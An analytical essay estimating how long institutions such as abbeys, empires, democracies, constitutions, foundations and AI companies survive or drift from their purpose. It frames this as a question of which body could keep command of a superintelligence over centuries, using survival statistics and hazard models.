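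For most of its history the house had no fixed order of succession. Whoever held power at court chose among the emperor's sons, brothers and other relatives, and eight women took the throne. Emperors had concubines, so there were usually several candidates. Laws passed in 1889 and 1947 restricted the throne to men descended through the male line, and emperors stopped taking concubines in the 20th century. Only one boy has been born into the family since 1965. As with constitutions that are easy to amend, loose rules seem to have helped the house survive, and the stricter modern rules have put it at risk.

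### Communes that mostly failed

Like abbeys, communes in the United States shared work, property and often a faith, but most of them failed quickly.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied 83 nineteenth-century communes to test the theory that demanding religious rules help people cooperate. If members have to give up alcohol, private property or contact with outsiders, people who only want to live off others' work will stay away, and those who remain have more reason to trust one another. Religious communes tended to outlast secular ones, such as those founded on socialist principles. Among the religious communes, those that demanded more lasted longer. Strict demands made no clear difference to secular communes, so founders can't assume that a monastery's discipline would work without its faith.

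Survival was poor even among religious communes. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a count of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, in which 63% of the religious ones and 17% of the secular ones lasted ten years. These figures imply a yearly risk of ending of about 4.5% for religious communes and 16% for secular ones. If the risk had stayed at 4.5%, only 1% of religious communes would have lasted a century.

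Bader and colleagues doubt that religion itself explains why religious communes last longer. They checked which communes listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. Of the 454 they could trace, 86% of the religious ones and 78% of the others had survived. When they adjusted for size, age, land ownership and several other features in the 233 communes with complete data, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. In the same analysis, communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of survival, and each extra year of age raised the odds by 8%.

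The study concludes that earlier research almost always reached the wrong answer, but that claim is too strong. Its estimate still gives religious communes about 48% higher odds of survival, though the sample is too small to tell whether this effect is real. Adjusting for age may also hide part of the benefit. If religion helps communes reach old age, comparing communes of the same age removes some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

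The study also shows how easily failures drop out of the data. Bader and colleagues could not trace 96 of the 550 communes in their original sample, and they think many of those had folded. Leaving them out gives a five-year failure rate of 19%. If all 96 had folded, the rate would be 33%.

### What chance alone would produce

When a study leaves out institutions that failed, whatever the survivors have in common looks like the reason they survived. This survivorship bias is a particular danger with very old institutions, because some would exist even if design made no difference.

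Suppose that every state faces the same constant risk of ending, with a mean lifespan of 298 years, as on Ciliberti's list. The share that lasts more than 1,000 years is then exp(−1000/298), or about 3.5%, which is about six out of 168 states. Those six would have lasted by chance, so historians who credited their wise institutions would be wrong, however persuasive their explanations.

Ciliberti's list includes at least four states that lasted more than 1,000 years: Elam, Venice, Rome and Byzantium. There are unlikely to be many more, because Rome and Byzantium are among the five longest-lived and lasted only slightly longer than that. So the list doesn't have so many very old states that we would need good design to explain them.

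Design could still affect how long states last without producing a visible surplus of very old ones. Suppose that one state in ten has a design that halves its hazard. About 19% of those states would last 1,000 years, compared with 3.5% of the others. The expected number of thousand-year-old states would rise from about six to about eight, which is too small a change to detect in a list of 168. Because ordinary states are nine times as common, only about 37% of the thousand-year-old states would have the better design, so someone who copied one of them would probably be copying an ordinary state that had been lucky.

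To credit a particular feature for an institution's long life, we would need to know how many failed institutions also had it. Florence, like Venice, used lotteries to fill public offices. From 1434 the Medici family and its allies got around them by controlling which names could be drawn, and by 1532 a Medici was duke. This one counterexample doesn't show that lotteries are useless, and the Venetian procedure was more elaborate, but Venice's long life alone can't show that lotteries help institutions last.

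Limited power is common among the institutions that lasted and may help explain why they did, but it hasn't always protected rulers. Later doges and most Japanese emperors had little power, and the papacy outlived the loss of its state. The Merovingian kings of the Franks were also figureheads for several decades while their chief officials governed, but in 751 one of those officials, Pepin, deposed the last of them with the pope's approval and took the crown himself. In any case, an institution that commands a superintelligence could protect itself as the Japanese emperors did only by letting someone else give the orders.

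## How fast institutions change while they survive

The offices of doge in Venice and emperor in Japan survived for centuries after losing most of their power. Founders who want an institution to keep both its command of a superintelligence and its original purpose therefore need to know how fast institutions lose power and drift from their purpose, as well as how long they last.

Researchers have measured how tightly rules bind a country's leaders, whether governments obey their written constitutions, and, much less well, whether organisations still do what their founders intended. No single scale covers all three, because the measures can move in opposite directions. In a 1971 ruling, the French Constitutional Council gave itself a power over legislation that the constitution's drafters hadn't intended. That would have raised a score for constraints on power and lowered one for loyalty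 to the founders. Territory isn't a good substitute for either score, since the shorter-lived empires Ciliberti studied didn't shrink before they ended.

### Democracies in decline

The best data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based in Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the fairness of elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful, such as free speech. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, used it to study what political scientists call autocratization, a substantial and sustained loss of democracy. They define an episode as follows:

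- It begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10.
- It continues as long as the index falls again at least once in every five years.
- It is over once the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or stops falling for long enough. The end date is the last year of decline.

A democracy breaks down if it stops holding multiparty elections for its executive, or if its elections become too unfair to count as democratic and stay that way for one election or five years.

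Between 1900 and 2019, democracies that were not already in decline went into serious decline 96 times in 4,374 country-years, or about 2.2% a year. If that rate were constant, half of democracies would begin their first serious decline within 32 years. The rate was 1.7% a year up to 1992 and 2.7% afterwards.

Of the 84 episodes of decline that had finished by 2019, 65 (77%) ended in democratic breakdown. Multiplying that share by the yearly rate of entering a decline gives about a 1.7% chance each year of entering one that ends in breakdown, or a half-life of around 41 years. The episodes lasted 4.7 years on average, not counting any years after democracy had broken down. Anyone who relied on a democratic government to command a superintelligence would typically have had less than five years between the first measurable loss of democracy and the end of the episode.

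Independent courts seem to help democracies last. Boese and colleagues found that democracies whose executives obeyed the courts were less likely to start declining and more likely to survive if they did. Stronger legislatures made no clear difference to either outcome. Richer countries were less likely to start declining, but wealth didn't protect them once a decline had begun. The result for courts fits Elkins and colleagues' finding that constitutional review helps constitutions last, though neither study can prove that the courts were the cause. A leader who plans to take more power often attacks the courts first, so weak courts may be an early symptom of decline. Boese and colleagues used the previous year's court ratings to reduce this problem, but some leaders prepare for longer than a year.

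Countries with long experience of democracy also had lower risk at both stages. If that experience causes the lower risk, the risk of decay falls as a democracy ages, unlike the risk of termination that Scheffer and colleagues found in premodern states. But a good record can be misleading. Mali became a democracy in the early 1990s, survived a crisis over its 1997 elections and then grew more democratic for years. Observers called it a model for Africa until soldiers took power in March 2012.

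*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries in an episode of decline at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005 but below the peak of 50 in 2021. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their episodes began, and 15 of those (54%) have already broken down. This share can't be compared with the earlier 77%, because these episodes are still in progress and eight of the 13 surviving democracies entered the list only in the last two years.

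The small fall from the peak isn't clearly good news either, because an episode also ends when a country stops getting worse. Nord and colleagues note that Russia and Türkiye left the list by becoming stable autocracies. Only four of the 11 episodes that dropped off the list in the latest report ended because things had improved.

The speed of decline varies widely. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral measure, Hungary fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025. The United States fell by 0.22 between 2023 and 2025, mostly in 2025. At Hungary's average pace, a fall that large would have taken nearly eight years. Since 2000, only six one-year drops anywhere have been larger than the American drop in 2025. Five followed military coups (two of them in Thailand) and one followed a self-coup. According to V-Dem's report, American elections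 remain largely unaffected.

These figures depend on experts' judgements, which could have become gloomier as talk of democratic decline spread. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, used measures that need less interpretation, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. These measures could miss a government that wins real elections after intimidating the press. The global rise since 2005 is less certain than the count of 44 suggests, though sharp cases such as a coup in Niger are not in doubt.

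The 2026 version of the dataset, which Our World in Data (2026) republishes, contains 680 episodes of countries moving toward either democracy or autocracy. Most either ended before the country changed from one to the other or could not have led to such a change. Many institutions became more constrained over time, and a survey that looked only for losses would miss them.

### Constitutional text and practice

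A government can break its constitution for decades without replacing it. The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg made the first large attempt to measure this in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). According to *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023), Law and Versteeg looked for 15 rights in 729 constitutions and compared each promise with what the government did. A government that fully protects six of the ten rights its constitution promises scores 0.6.

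A government can do well on such a score by promising very little. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* reports that Law and Versteeg ranked China's constitution among the 25 worst shams for 1986. By 2006 it had moved to their list of the 25 weakest constitutions, which promise little and deliver little. Founders who judged a commanding institution by how well it complied with its charter could be misled in the same way if its leaders had quietly cut the charter down to rules they were happy to follow.

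Gutmann and colleagues tried to reduce this problem. For each of 14 rules, such as free speech and judicial independence, a country scores 1 if its constitution contains the rule and the government keeps it, 0 if the constitution contains the rule and the government breaks it, and 0.5 if the constitution doesn't contain it. A government that keeps one promise out of one therefore scores lower than a government that keeps five out of five.

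Data on 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 show that average compliance with constitutions rose, mostly around 1990, so there is no general law that governments drift away from their constitutions. But the average mixes old constitutions with new ones, and half of all constitutions last less than 19 years. The average therefore doesn't show whether compliance with a particular constitution falls as it ages, which is what the founders of a commanding institution would want to know.

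Measures of how well governments comply with their constitutions often disagree. V-Dem asks specialists whether members of the executive respect the constitution, and their answers correlate at only about 0.7 with the scores Gutmann and colleagues calculated, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. For China, the calculated score fell over the past century while the experts' rating rose dramatically. The experts' rating also put China above the United States in 2020, which Gutmann and colleagues find hard to justify.

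Compliance was almost half a standard deviation higher when a constitution allowed for the dismissal of a head of state or government who broke its rules, after adjusting for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends. About a quarter of the observations had such a clause. Oaths to uphold the constitution were far more common, at 81%, but made no detectable difference. A country may add a dismissal clause in the same years that it starts taking its constitution seriously, so the clause may explain only part of the difference in compliance.

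When an institution has drifted from its charter, replacing the charter might improve compliance. In *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt compared how well governments complied with their constitutions in the five years before and after each constitutional change. Compliance improved after a country adopted a new constitution, even though new constitutions tended to place more limits on the government. Amendments had no significant effect. However, new constitutions often follow the fall of a dictator, which could itself improve compliance, and five years is a short time to judge by.

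If the effect is real, founders face a trade-off. Elkins and colleagues found that easy amendment helps a charter survive, but it doesn't seem to make leaders obey the charter. A new charter may make leaders obey, but the people who write it can choose a different purpose.

### Foundations and long-term funds

Charitable foundations seem to resemble a commanding institution more closely in one respect, because a founder gives a board resources and a purpose and then dies. The evidence on how often boards abandon that purpose is poor.

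In the most careful study, *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), the law professor Brian Galle combined a large archive of foundations' tax returns with data on their donors. He found that overhead, the ratio of administrative expenses to grants, rose by about 12% as soon as the last living donor died. A foundation that had spent 10 cents on administration for every dollar of grants would then spend about 11 cents.

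The timing makes this more convincing than a comparison of old and young foundations, since managers can't usually choose when a donor dies. The effect might have a harmless cause, such as a large bequest that arrives at the same time and requires more staff. But Galle's explanation, that managers have their own interests and a living donor watches them, is plausible. The effect is modest, and a foundation can become more expensive to run without changing what it funds.

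Claims about changes of purpose mostly rest on famous cases. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* argues that the Ford Foundation, set up in 1936 by Henry Ford and his son Edsel, grew after their deaths into the kind of professional charity Henry Ford distrusted. His grandson, Henry Ford II, made a similar complaint when he resigned from the board in 1976. But the foundation's charter listed only scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare, so the trustees broke no clear instruction. Foundations chosen because they drifted also can't show how common drift is.

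Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* discusses Heather Higgins's argument that most legal tools for enforcing a donor's wishes don't work and that founders should set a closing date instead. Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, required his foundation to spend all its money and close after his death. If Higgins is right, the best way to keep an institution from drifting from its founder's wishes is to limit its lifespan, which doesn't help a plan that needs one institution in charge for centuries.

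People who want to invest money now and give it away much later have tried harder than most to estimate the yearly chance that someone will seize the money, lose it or spend it on something else. Their plan works only if growth outpaces that risk. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors can do more good this way. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, examined the idea in *Investing to Give* (2020) and later launched a fund for it.

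One estimate in the online debate about these funds puts that chance below 2% a year. Critics have replied that no charities with a clear founding purpose ever did that well, if changes of purpose count as losses. Benedictine abbeys closed at a rate of only 0.18% a year, which is evidence against the critics' claim, but it doesn't settle the matter because the list of closures doesn't show how many abbeys stayed open after their monks had stopped living by the rule. Half of the funds would still be intact after about 35 years at a rate of 2%, or after 385 years at 0.18%.

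Both sides also cite the waqfs, perpetual charitable endowments in the Islamic world. There were probably tens of thousands of them, and very few survive. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an exchange on an internet forum, includes a good objection to treating this as proof of a high yearly risk. If many endowments fail for the same reason, any number of failures can be consistent with a low yearly risk.

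Suppose there is a 0.3% chance each year that a ruler confiscates every endowment in his empire. The chance that this happens at least once in 700 years is 88%, however many endowments there are. Because a single confiscation would end them all, thousands of failures may provide little more evidence than one would. Each founder's institution would still face the same 88% chance of being confiscated.

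The same exchange describes a trust that survived in law but lost most of its value. Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate who died in 1919, left a will that kept most of his fortune from his descendants until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. The trust paid out in 2011. By one participant's calculation, it had shrunk from about $400 million to $100 million in today's money without any scandal or seizure, losing about 1.5% a year during a century of strong economic growth. These figures come from a forum comment, not an audit.

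A donor can tolerate far more of this risk than the founders of a commanding institution can. If a fund earns 5% a year after inflation and has a 2% yearly chance of total loss, its expected value after a century is 17 times its starting value, even though there is an 87% chance that nothing is left. A donor can rely on that average by spreading money over many funds. Sole command of a superintelligence can go to only one institution, so at the same yearly risk, its founders would have only about a one-in-eight chance that it stays loyal for the century.

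### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the companies building the most capable AI systems were founded with unusual promises about how they would be governed, and both have already changed those promises substantially.

OpenAI's changes are easiest to follow in order:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI as a non-profit, free from any need to make a financial return. |
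| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes a charter that puts its duty to humanity first and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI before it. |
| March 2019 | It creates a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and caps the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. |
| November 2023 | The non-profit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive. He returns within five days, and most of the directors who removed him leave. |
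| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes a new structure in which the non-profit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. |
| May 2025 | After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it says the non-profit will keep control. |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit holds about 26% of it and appoints its directors. The caps on investors' returns end. |

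OpenAI went from banning private gain to capping it in just over three years, and removed the cap less than seven years later. It also changed its stated mission. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. In its filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, it dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

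OpenAI has explained these changes mainly by its need for money. In 2019 it said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it could not raise this money as a charity. It later said that investors large enough to meet its needs wanted ordinary shares. Critics, including former employees who signed an open letter in April 2025, argued that the plan at that time would remove the safeguards the founders had created for when large sums were at stake. OpenAI then kept the non-profit in control, so the critics and the attorneys general may have prevented the largest change. Some critics still doubt that this control has much effect, because nearly the same people sit on the boards of the non-profit and the company.

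The events of November 2023 are the most informative for anyone designing a commanding institution. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, probably for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board needed their cooperation, so its legal power wasn't enough. A board that had explained its reasons better might have won, so this doesn't prove that boards can't remove a popular head.

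Anthropic's best-known promise lasted two years and five months. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The second version, in October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

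Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that stopping model training while competitors went ahead would help no one. The new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports. Critics saw the change as evidence that a company keeps a voluntary promise only until doing so puts it at a disadvantage. They have a point, since Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals would keep going. But Kaplan could still be right. If a pause would only hand the lead to a less careful company, keeping the promise might defeat its purpose, and it is then unclear whether dropping the promise was decay.

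Two companies are too few to establish a base rate. They are also famous partly because their promises were unusual, and both changed those promises while growing extremely fast and competing for money and staff. A reliable estimate would need a list of every AI company that made such commitments, including those that kept them and so made no news, with the date of each promise and each change.

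## From yearly risk to survival over centuries

An empire on Ciliberti's list had about a one in 300 chance of ending in any given year. Even with a yearly risk that small, an institution has less than a one in five chance of lasting 500 years.

### Survival at 100, 300 and 500 years

If the hazard is constant and the mean lifespan is m years, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−t/m). The table applies this formula to the rates measured for abbeys, empires and dynasties. For written constitutions, the table halves the chance of survival every 19 years.

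| Comparison | 100 years | 300 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictine abbeys, mean 555 years | exp(−100/555) = 84% | exp(−300/555) = 58% | exp(−500/555) = 41% |
| Ciliberti's empires, mean 298 years | exp(−100/298) = 71% | exp(−300/298) = 37% | exp(−500/298) = 19% |
| Arbesman's empires, mean 220 years | exp(−100/220) = 63% | exp(−300/220) = 26% | exp(−500/220) = 10% |
| Chinese dynasties, mean 98 years | exp(−100/98) = 36% | exp(−300/98) = 5% | exp(−500/98) = 0.6% |
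| Written constitutions, half-life 19 years | 0.5^(100/19) = 2.6% | 0.5^(300/19) = 0.002% | 0.5^(500/19) = 0.000001% |
| Constant hazard, mean 200 years | exp(−100/200) = 61% | exp(−300/200) = 22% | exp(−500/200) = 8% |
| Hazard that rises for 200 years, mean about 200 years | exp(−0.225) = 80% | exp(−1.8) = 17% | exp(−3.6) = 3% |

A few doubtful cases have little effect on Ciliberti's estimates. Without Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India, the two longest-lived polities on his list, the mean lifespan falls from 298 years to 277, and the chance of lasting 500 years falls from 19% to 16%. The choice of which institutions to use as a comparison matters far more, since a plan that relies on a charter starts from a survival rate near zero.

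The last row uses the simplified, illustrative version of the result from Scheffer and colleagues, in which the hazard rises in a straight line to 0.9% a year at age 200 and then stays constant. The exponents are the total hazard up to each age. In the first century the hazard averages 0.225% a year, which adds up to 0.225. By age 200 the total is 0.9, and each later century adds another 0.9. Compared with a constant hazard that gives the same mean lifespan, an institution is more likely to survive to any age up to about 225 years, and less likely to survive to any age beyond that. A 100-year plan would look safer than under the constant hazard, while a 500-year plan would have less than half the chance of lasting.

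That row also assumes that the risk levels off. If it kept rising in the same straight line, the chance of lasting 500 years would be 0.4% instead of 3%. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a reason why the pressure on an empire might keep growing. In their model, the cost of administering an empire grows exponentially until it cancels out expansion and then reverses it:

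dx/dt = rx(1 − exp(αt))

Here x is territory, t is time measured from the empire's peak, r is its rate of expansion and α is the growth rate of the burden. They fitted the curve to 14 empires. For Britain, they estimated α at about 7% a year. Britain's overseas colonial staff grew from roughly 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954, a growth rate they put at 5% to 7% a year.

This is weak evidence that institutions age. All 14 empires had already risen and fallen, so a curve that rises and falls was bound to fit them fairly well. Roman and his co-authors also smoothed out changes they saw as implausibly abrupt, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, even though Brazil did become independent in 1822. The spending used to measure the burden in Qing China rose mainly because the dynasty was fighting rebellions, which could be a symptom of decline as much as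 a cause.

### The hazard a 500-year plan would need

For the founders' institution to have a 90% chance of lasting 500 years, its yearly risk of ending, h, must be about 0.021% (exp(−500h) = 0.9, so h = 0.105/500). That is one-sixteenth of the rate for Ciliberti's empires and less than an eighth of the rate for Benedictine abbeys. That risk implies a mean lifespan of about 4,750 years, nearly as long as states have existed.

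Protecting an institution from every outside threat might not be enough to reach this target. Even if abbeys had faced only internal failures, at a rate of about one per 1,700 years for each abbey, just 75% would have lasted 500 years.

Nobody could confirm in advance that a design meets the target. To be 95% confident that the hazard is no higher than 0.021% a year, an observer would need to see institutions of that design last a combined 14,200 years or so without a single failure. All the national constitutions from 1789 to 2006 add up to only about 13,500 years, and 600 of them ended in that time.

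The yearly risk could start higher if it kept falling. *Survival Strategies* (2008) works out the case in which each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's. The total risk over all future years then equals the risk from 1/(1 − b) years at the starting rate. If b is 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the starting rate.

If an institution started with the same yearly risk of ending as Ciliberti's empires and that risk stayed constant, it would have a 90% chance of surviving about 31 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk would have to fall by about 3.2% a year from the start, halving every 21 or 22 years indefinitely. None of the catalogues of states shows anything like this. The risk for written constitutions falls with age, but more slowly and from a much higher level.

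Keeping a spare also lowers the risk. The same paper discusses copying data onto a second hard drive that fails independently of the first. Suppose two bodies could each take over command if the other failed, each independently had a one in 298 chance of failing in any year, and a replacement for a failed body was ready by the next year. Both would fail in the same year about once in 89,000 years.

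The calculation depends almost entirely on the two bodies failing independently. If a tenth of failures hit both at once, the chance of lasting 500 years would drop from over 99% to about 84%. The real share may be higher, given how many abbeys closed together in 1802 and 1803. Unlike hard drives, the two bodies could also compete for control. Either could falsely claim that the other had failed and use the rule to seize command.

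### Adding decay

The table covers only termination, but an institution can decay without ending. If the termination hazard h and the decay hazard d are independent, they add, and the chance that an institution still exists and serves its purpose after t years is exp(−(h + d)t).

Nobody has measured d for ruling institutions over centuries, so this example is only illustrative. Let h be 1/298, or 0.336% a year. Let d be 0.5% a year, which is less than a third of the rate at which democracies have entered declines that ended in breakdown.

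- After 100 years, exp(−0.00836 × 100) = 43%.
- After 300 years, exp(−0.00836 × 300) = 8%.
- After 500 years, exp(−0.00836 × 500) = 1.5%.

At these rates, about 60% of institutions would decay before they ended, and an observer who checked only whether they still existed would miss the decay. After 300 years, 37% would still exist, but only 22% of those would still serve their original purpose.

The risks of ending and of decaying may not be independent. If the same weaknesses cause both, the chance of avoiding both for 300 years would be above 8%, but no higher than 22%, which is the chance of avoiding decay. If giving up power helps an institution survive, as it probably helped Japan's emperors, the chance would be below 8%. A bad succession is one way an institution ends or decays, so the earlier calculation about safe handovers covers part of the same risk. Multiplying the two results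 would count that part twice.

### When institutions differ in strength

The simple table could be too pessimistic. It assumes that every institution of a given kind faces the same hazard, but Elkins and colleagues estimate that the hazard is about 0.7% a year for flexible constitutions and 4.1% for rigid ones.

If 1,000 new constitutions were split evenly between flexible and rigid, about 248 of the flexible ones and eight of the rigid ones would remain after 100 years. The group's average hazard would have fallen from 2.4% a year to 0.8%, although no constitution had become safer. Applying the 2.4% rate throughout would have predicted 91 survivors instead of 256.

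Real institutions probably vary more smoothly than this. Suppose that each one has a hazard of z × h for its whole life, where z averages 1 among new institutions and has a variance of v. Strong institutions have a low z. If z follows a gamma distribution, averaging exp(−zht) over all its values gives:

S(t) = (1 + vht)^(−1/v)

The hazard of the surviving group at age t is then h/(1 + vht), which falls as t rises. Demographers also use the gamma distribution to study death rates in old age. According to *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, one reason to use a gamma distribution is that in many models of this kind, z comes to follow one among the survivors even if it started with a different distribution.

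With v = 1 and h = 1/298, the chance of lasting 500 years is 1/(1 + 500/298), or 37%, compared with 19% under a constant hazard.

For empires, though, a v of 1 is almost certainly too high. It implies that 23% of them should last 1,000 years, or about 39 of the 168 on Ciliberti's list. About five did, close to the six that a constant hazard predicts. The spread of lifespans also suggests that v is small. In this model, the standard deviation exceeds the mean by more as v rises, and Ciliberti's standard deviation of 310 years and mean of 298 years correspond to a v of only about 0.04. At that value, the chance of lasting 500 years is close to the 19% that a constant hazard predicts.

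If 19% of past empires lasted 500 years, a new empire about which nothing else is known has a 19% chance of doing so, however much past empires varied in strength. That variation causes errors when someone measures the yearly rate of collapse over the first few decades and extends it over centuries.

The table does this for constitutions. With a v of 0.5 and a half-life of 19 years, 23% of constitutions are still in force at age 50, between the two figures that Elkins and colleagues give. The share falls to 10% at 100 years, 1.8% at 300 and 0.7% at 500. So the table's figure for 300 years could be about 1,000 times too low, but a plan that depended on one charter for that long would still fail 98% of the time.

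The benefit of mixing strong and weak institutions also has a limit. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this benefit fades over time unless some members of the group have a hazard very close to zero. If war alone gave every institution a 0.1% yearly risk of ending, none could have more than a 61% chance of lasting 500 years. But shocks may not impose a minimum risk on every institution. In a Washington State University release, the archaeologist Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society. If so, a strong state could survive a drought that ended a weak one.

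### Predicting from age alone

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have more time left the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably stay in print longer than one published three years ago. Ord shows that the effect doesn't require things to grow stronger under stress, although some writers, notably Nassim Taleb, link the two. The old book may have been better from the start, and its age is evidence of that. An institution could even become more fragile every year while an observer who saw it survive rightly became more confident that it would last.

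Ord's argument works even if each institution's hazard rises as a power of its age, such as the square, provided that institutions differ enough in strength. It fails if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. So if the hazard of institutions grew at the same rate as the administrative burden that Roman and colleagues describe, having survived a long time would not be a good sign for an institution's future.

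The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long an institution will last from its age alone. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life and so will last at least as long again. More generally, the chance that it will last at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). The US Constitution has been in force for 237 years, so the rule gives it a 32% chance of lasting another 500.

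Gott thought of his rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He predicted that the wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. He later made predictions for the 44 plays running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and for the 313 world leaders then in power. According to Ord, 42 of the plays had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% ranges, and the ranges were also right for 94% of the leaders.

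Those ranges were wide. A leader who had been in power for four years was predicted to stay for between five more weeks and 156 more years.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identifies a more serious problem with the tests. In any large group chosen without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives. The rule will therefore pass a test on the group as a whole even if it is useless for any particular member. For example, it gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of living to 120. Caves, a physicist, collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and chose the six over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

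Gott also defended the rule with Bayes's theorem. He treated every order of magnitude of lifespan as equally likely, then gave long lifespans less weight because something that lasts long could have been observed at many other ages. Caves replies that long-lived things are also more likely to still exist when someone looks, which cancels Gott's adjustment. The observer is left with their earlier beliefs about how long the thing will last, except that lifespans shorter than its current age are ruled out. Ord is more sympathetic to Gott's argument but agrees that it depends on knowing nothing else about the thing in question.

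Caves accepts Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale, and he points out that human institutions usually have one. The catalogues of past states provide a time scale for ruling institutions. They suggest that a 20-year-old empire has about a 37% chance of lasting another 300 years, compared with 6% under Gott's rule.

Neither idea helps a newly founded institution. Gott's rule can't be applied at the founding, when the institution has no age, and after a year it gives a 0.2% chance of lasting another 500 years. Ord traces a similar rule to the mathematician Laplace. It puts the chance that a run of n successes ends at the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Applied to years, this rule gives a new institution only a one in three chance of surviving its first two, but about 93% of written constitutions lasted that long.

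The Lindy effect doesn't help either, because the weak institutions in a new group have not yet failed, and the founders can't tell whether theirs is one of them. They could instead give command to a very old institution. Its age would show that it can survive the dangers it has already faced, but those have never included commanding a superintelligence.

### What a successor would inherit

Some of the endings in Kemp's catalogue are full collapses and others are only changes of ruling group, so what a successor inherited varied. When a state breaks up, its successors usually divide what it owned. Fifteen countries emerged from the Soviet Union in 1991, and they split its land, factories and most of its armed forces. Its nuclear weapons were at first spread across four of these countries, but by the end of 1996 Russia held them all. Command of an obedient superintelligence might likewise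 pass whole to a single successor. That would be closer to a change of dynasty in China than to the fall of Rome, because the new family often took over a working throne and much of the old bureaucracy.

If command does pass whole, the founders should care about who gets it as well as when they lose it. Over 500 years, there would be an average of 1.7 terminations at the rate for Ciliberti's empires and about five at the rate for Chinese dynasties. Suppose, for illustration, that one successor in five would be a disaster. At the lower rate, the chance of avoiding a disastrous successor for 500 years is exp(−0.2 × 500/298), or 71%. But people who win power in a coup are not a random sample, so one in five could be far too low.

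CSER's stricter rule ignores a 20-year loss of sovereignty. That is reasonable for a country that recovers from an occupation, but a superintelligence that obeyed a usurper for even 20 years could do damage that the rightful institution could never undo.

### Persistence or planned handover

Founders could avoid needing a 500-year institution by giving command for a fixed term. For the commanding institution to have a 90% chance of surviving its term, the term could last at most about 31 years at the failure rate of Ciliberti's empires, ten years at that of Chinese dynasties, and just under three years at that of constitutions.

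When the term ends, command either lapses and people decide afresh what to do, under a plan for expiry, or passes to a new institution, under a plan for scheduled handover. A handover plan for 500 years needs a long chain of institutions. Whether a chain is safer than one lasting institution depends on how risk changes as an institution ages. The table compares one institution with 20 that each serve for 25 years. The last column assumes, again only as an example, that each of the 19 handovers has a 97% chance of being safe.

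| Pattern of risk | One institution for 500 years | Twenty in turn, perfect handovers | Twenty in turn, 97% safe handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean 298 years | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| Hazard that rises for 200 years | 3% | 75% | 42% |
| Unequal strength, v = 1 and h = 1/298 | 37% | 20% | 11% |

If institutions weaken with age, replacing them early is much safer. If they differ in strength, early replacement is a mistake, because each handover swaps an institution that has already lasted for an untested one. If the hazard is constant, handovers add their own risk with no benefit. The 75% in the middle row is the least reliable figure in the table, because it depends on very low risks in the first 25 years, the period in which the catalogues are most likely to be missing states that failed.

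Planned expiry also limits how long the founders' mistakes last, since they may be wrong about what the institution should do or who should run it. A design that gives a good institution a 90% chance of lasting 500 years would do the same for a bad one. But founders who choose expiry give up control over what happens after the term, and that control was the main reason for wanting a lasting institution.

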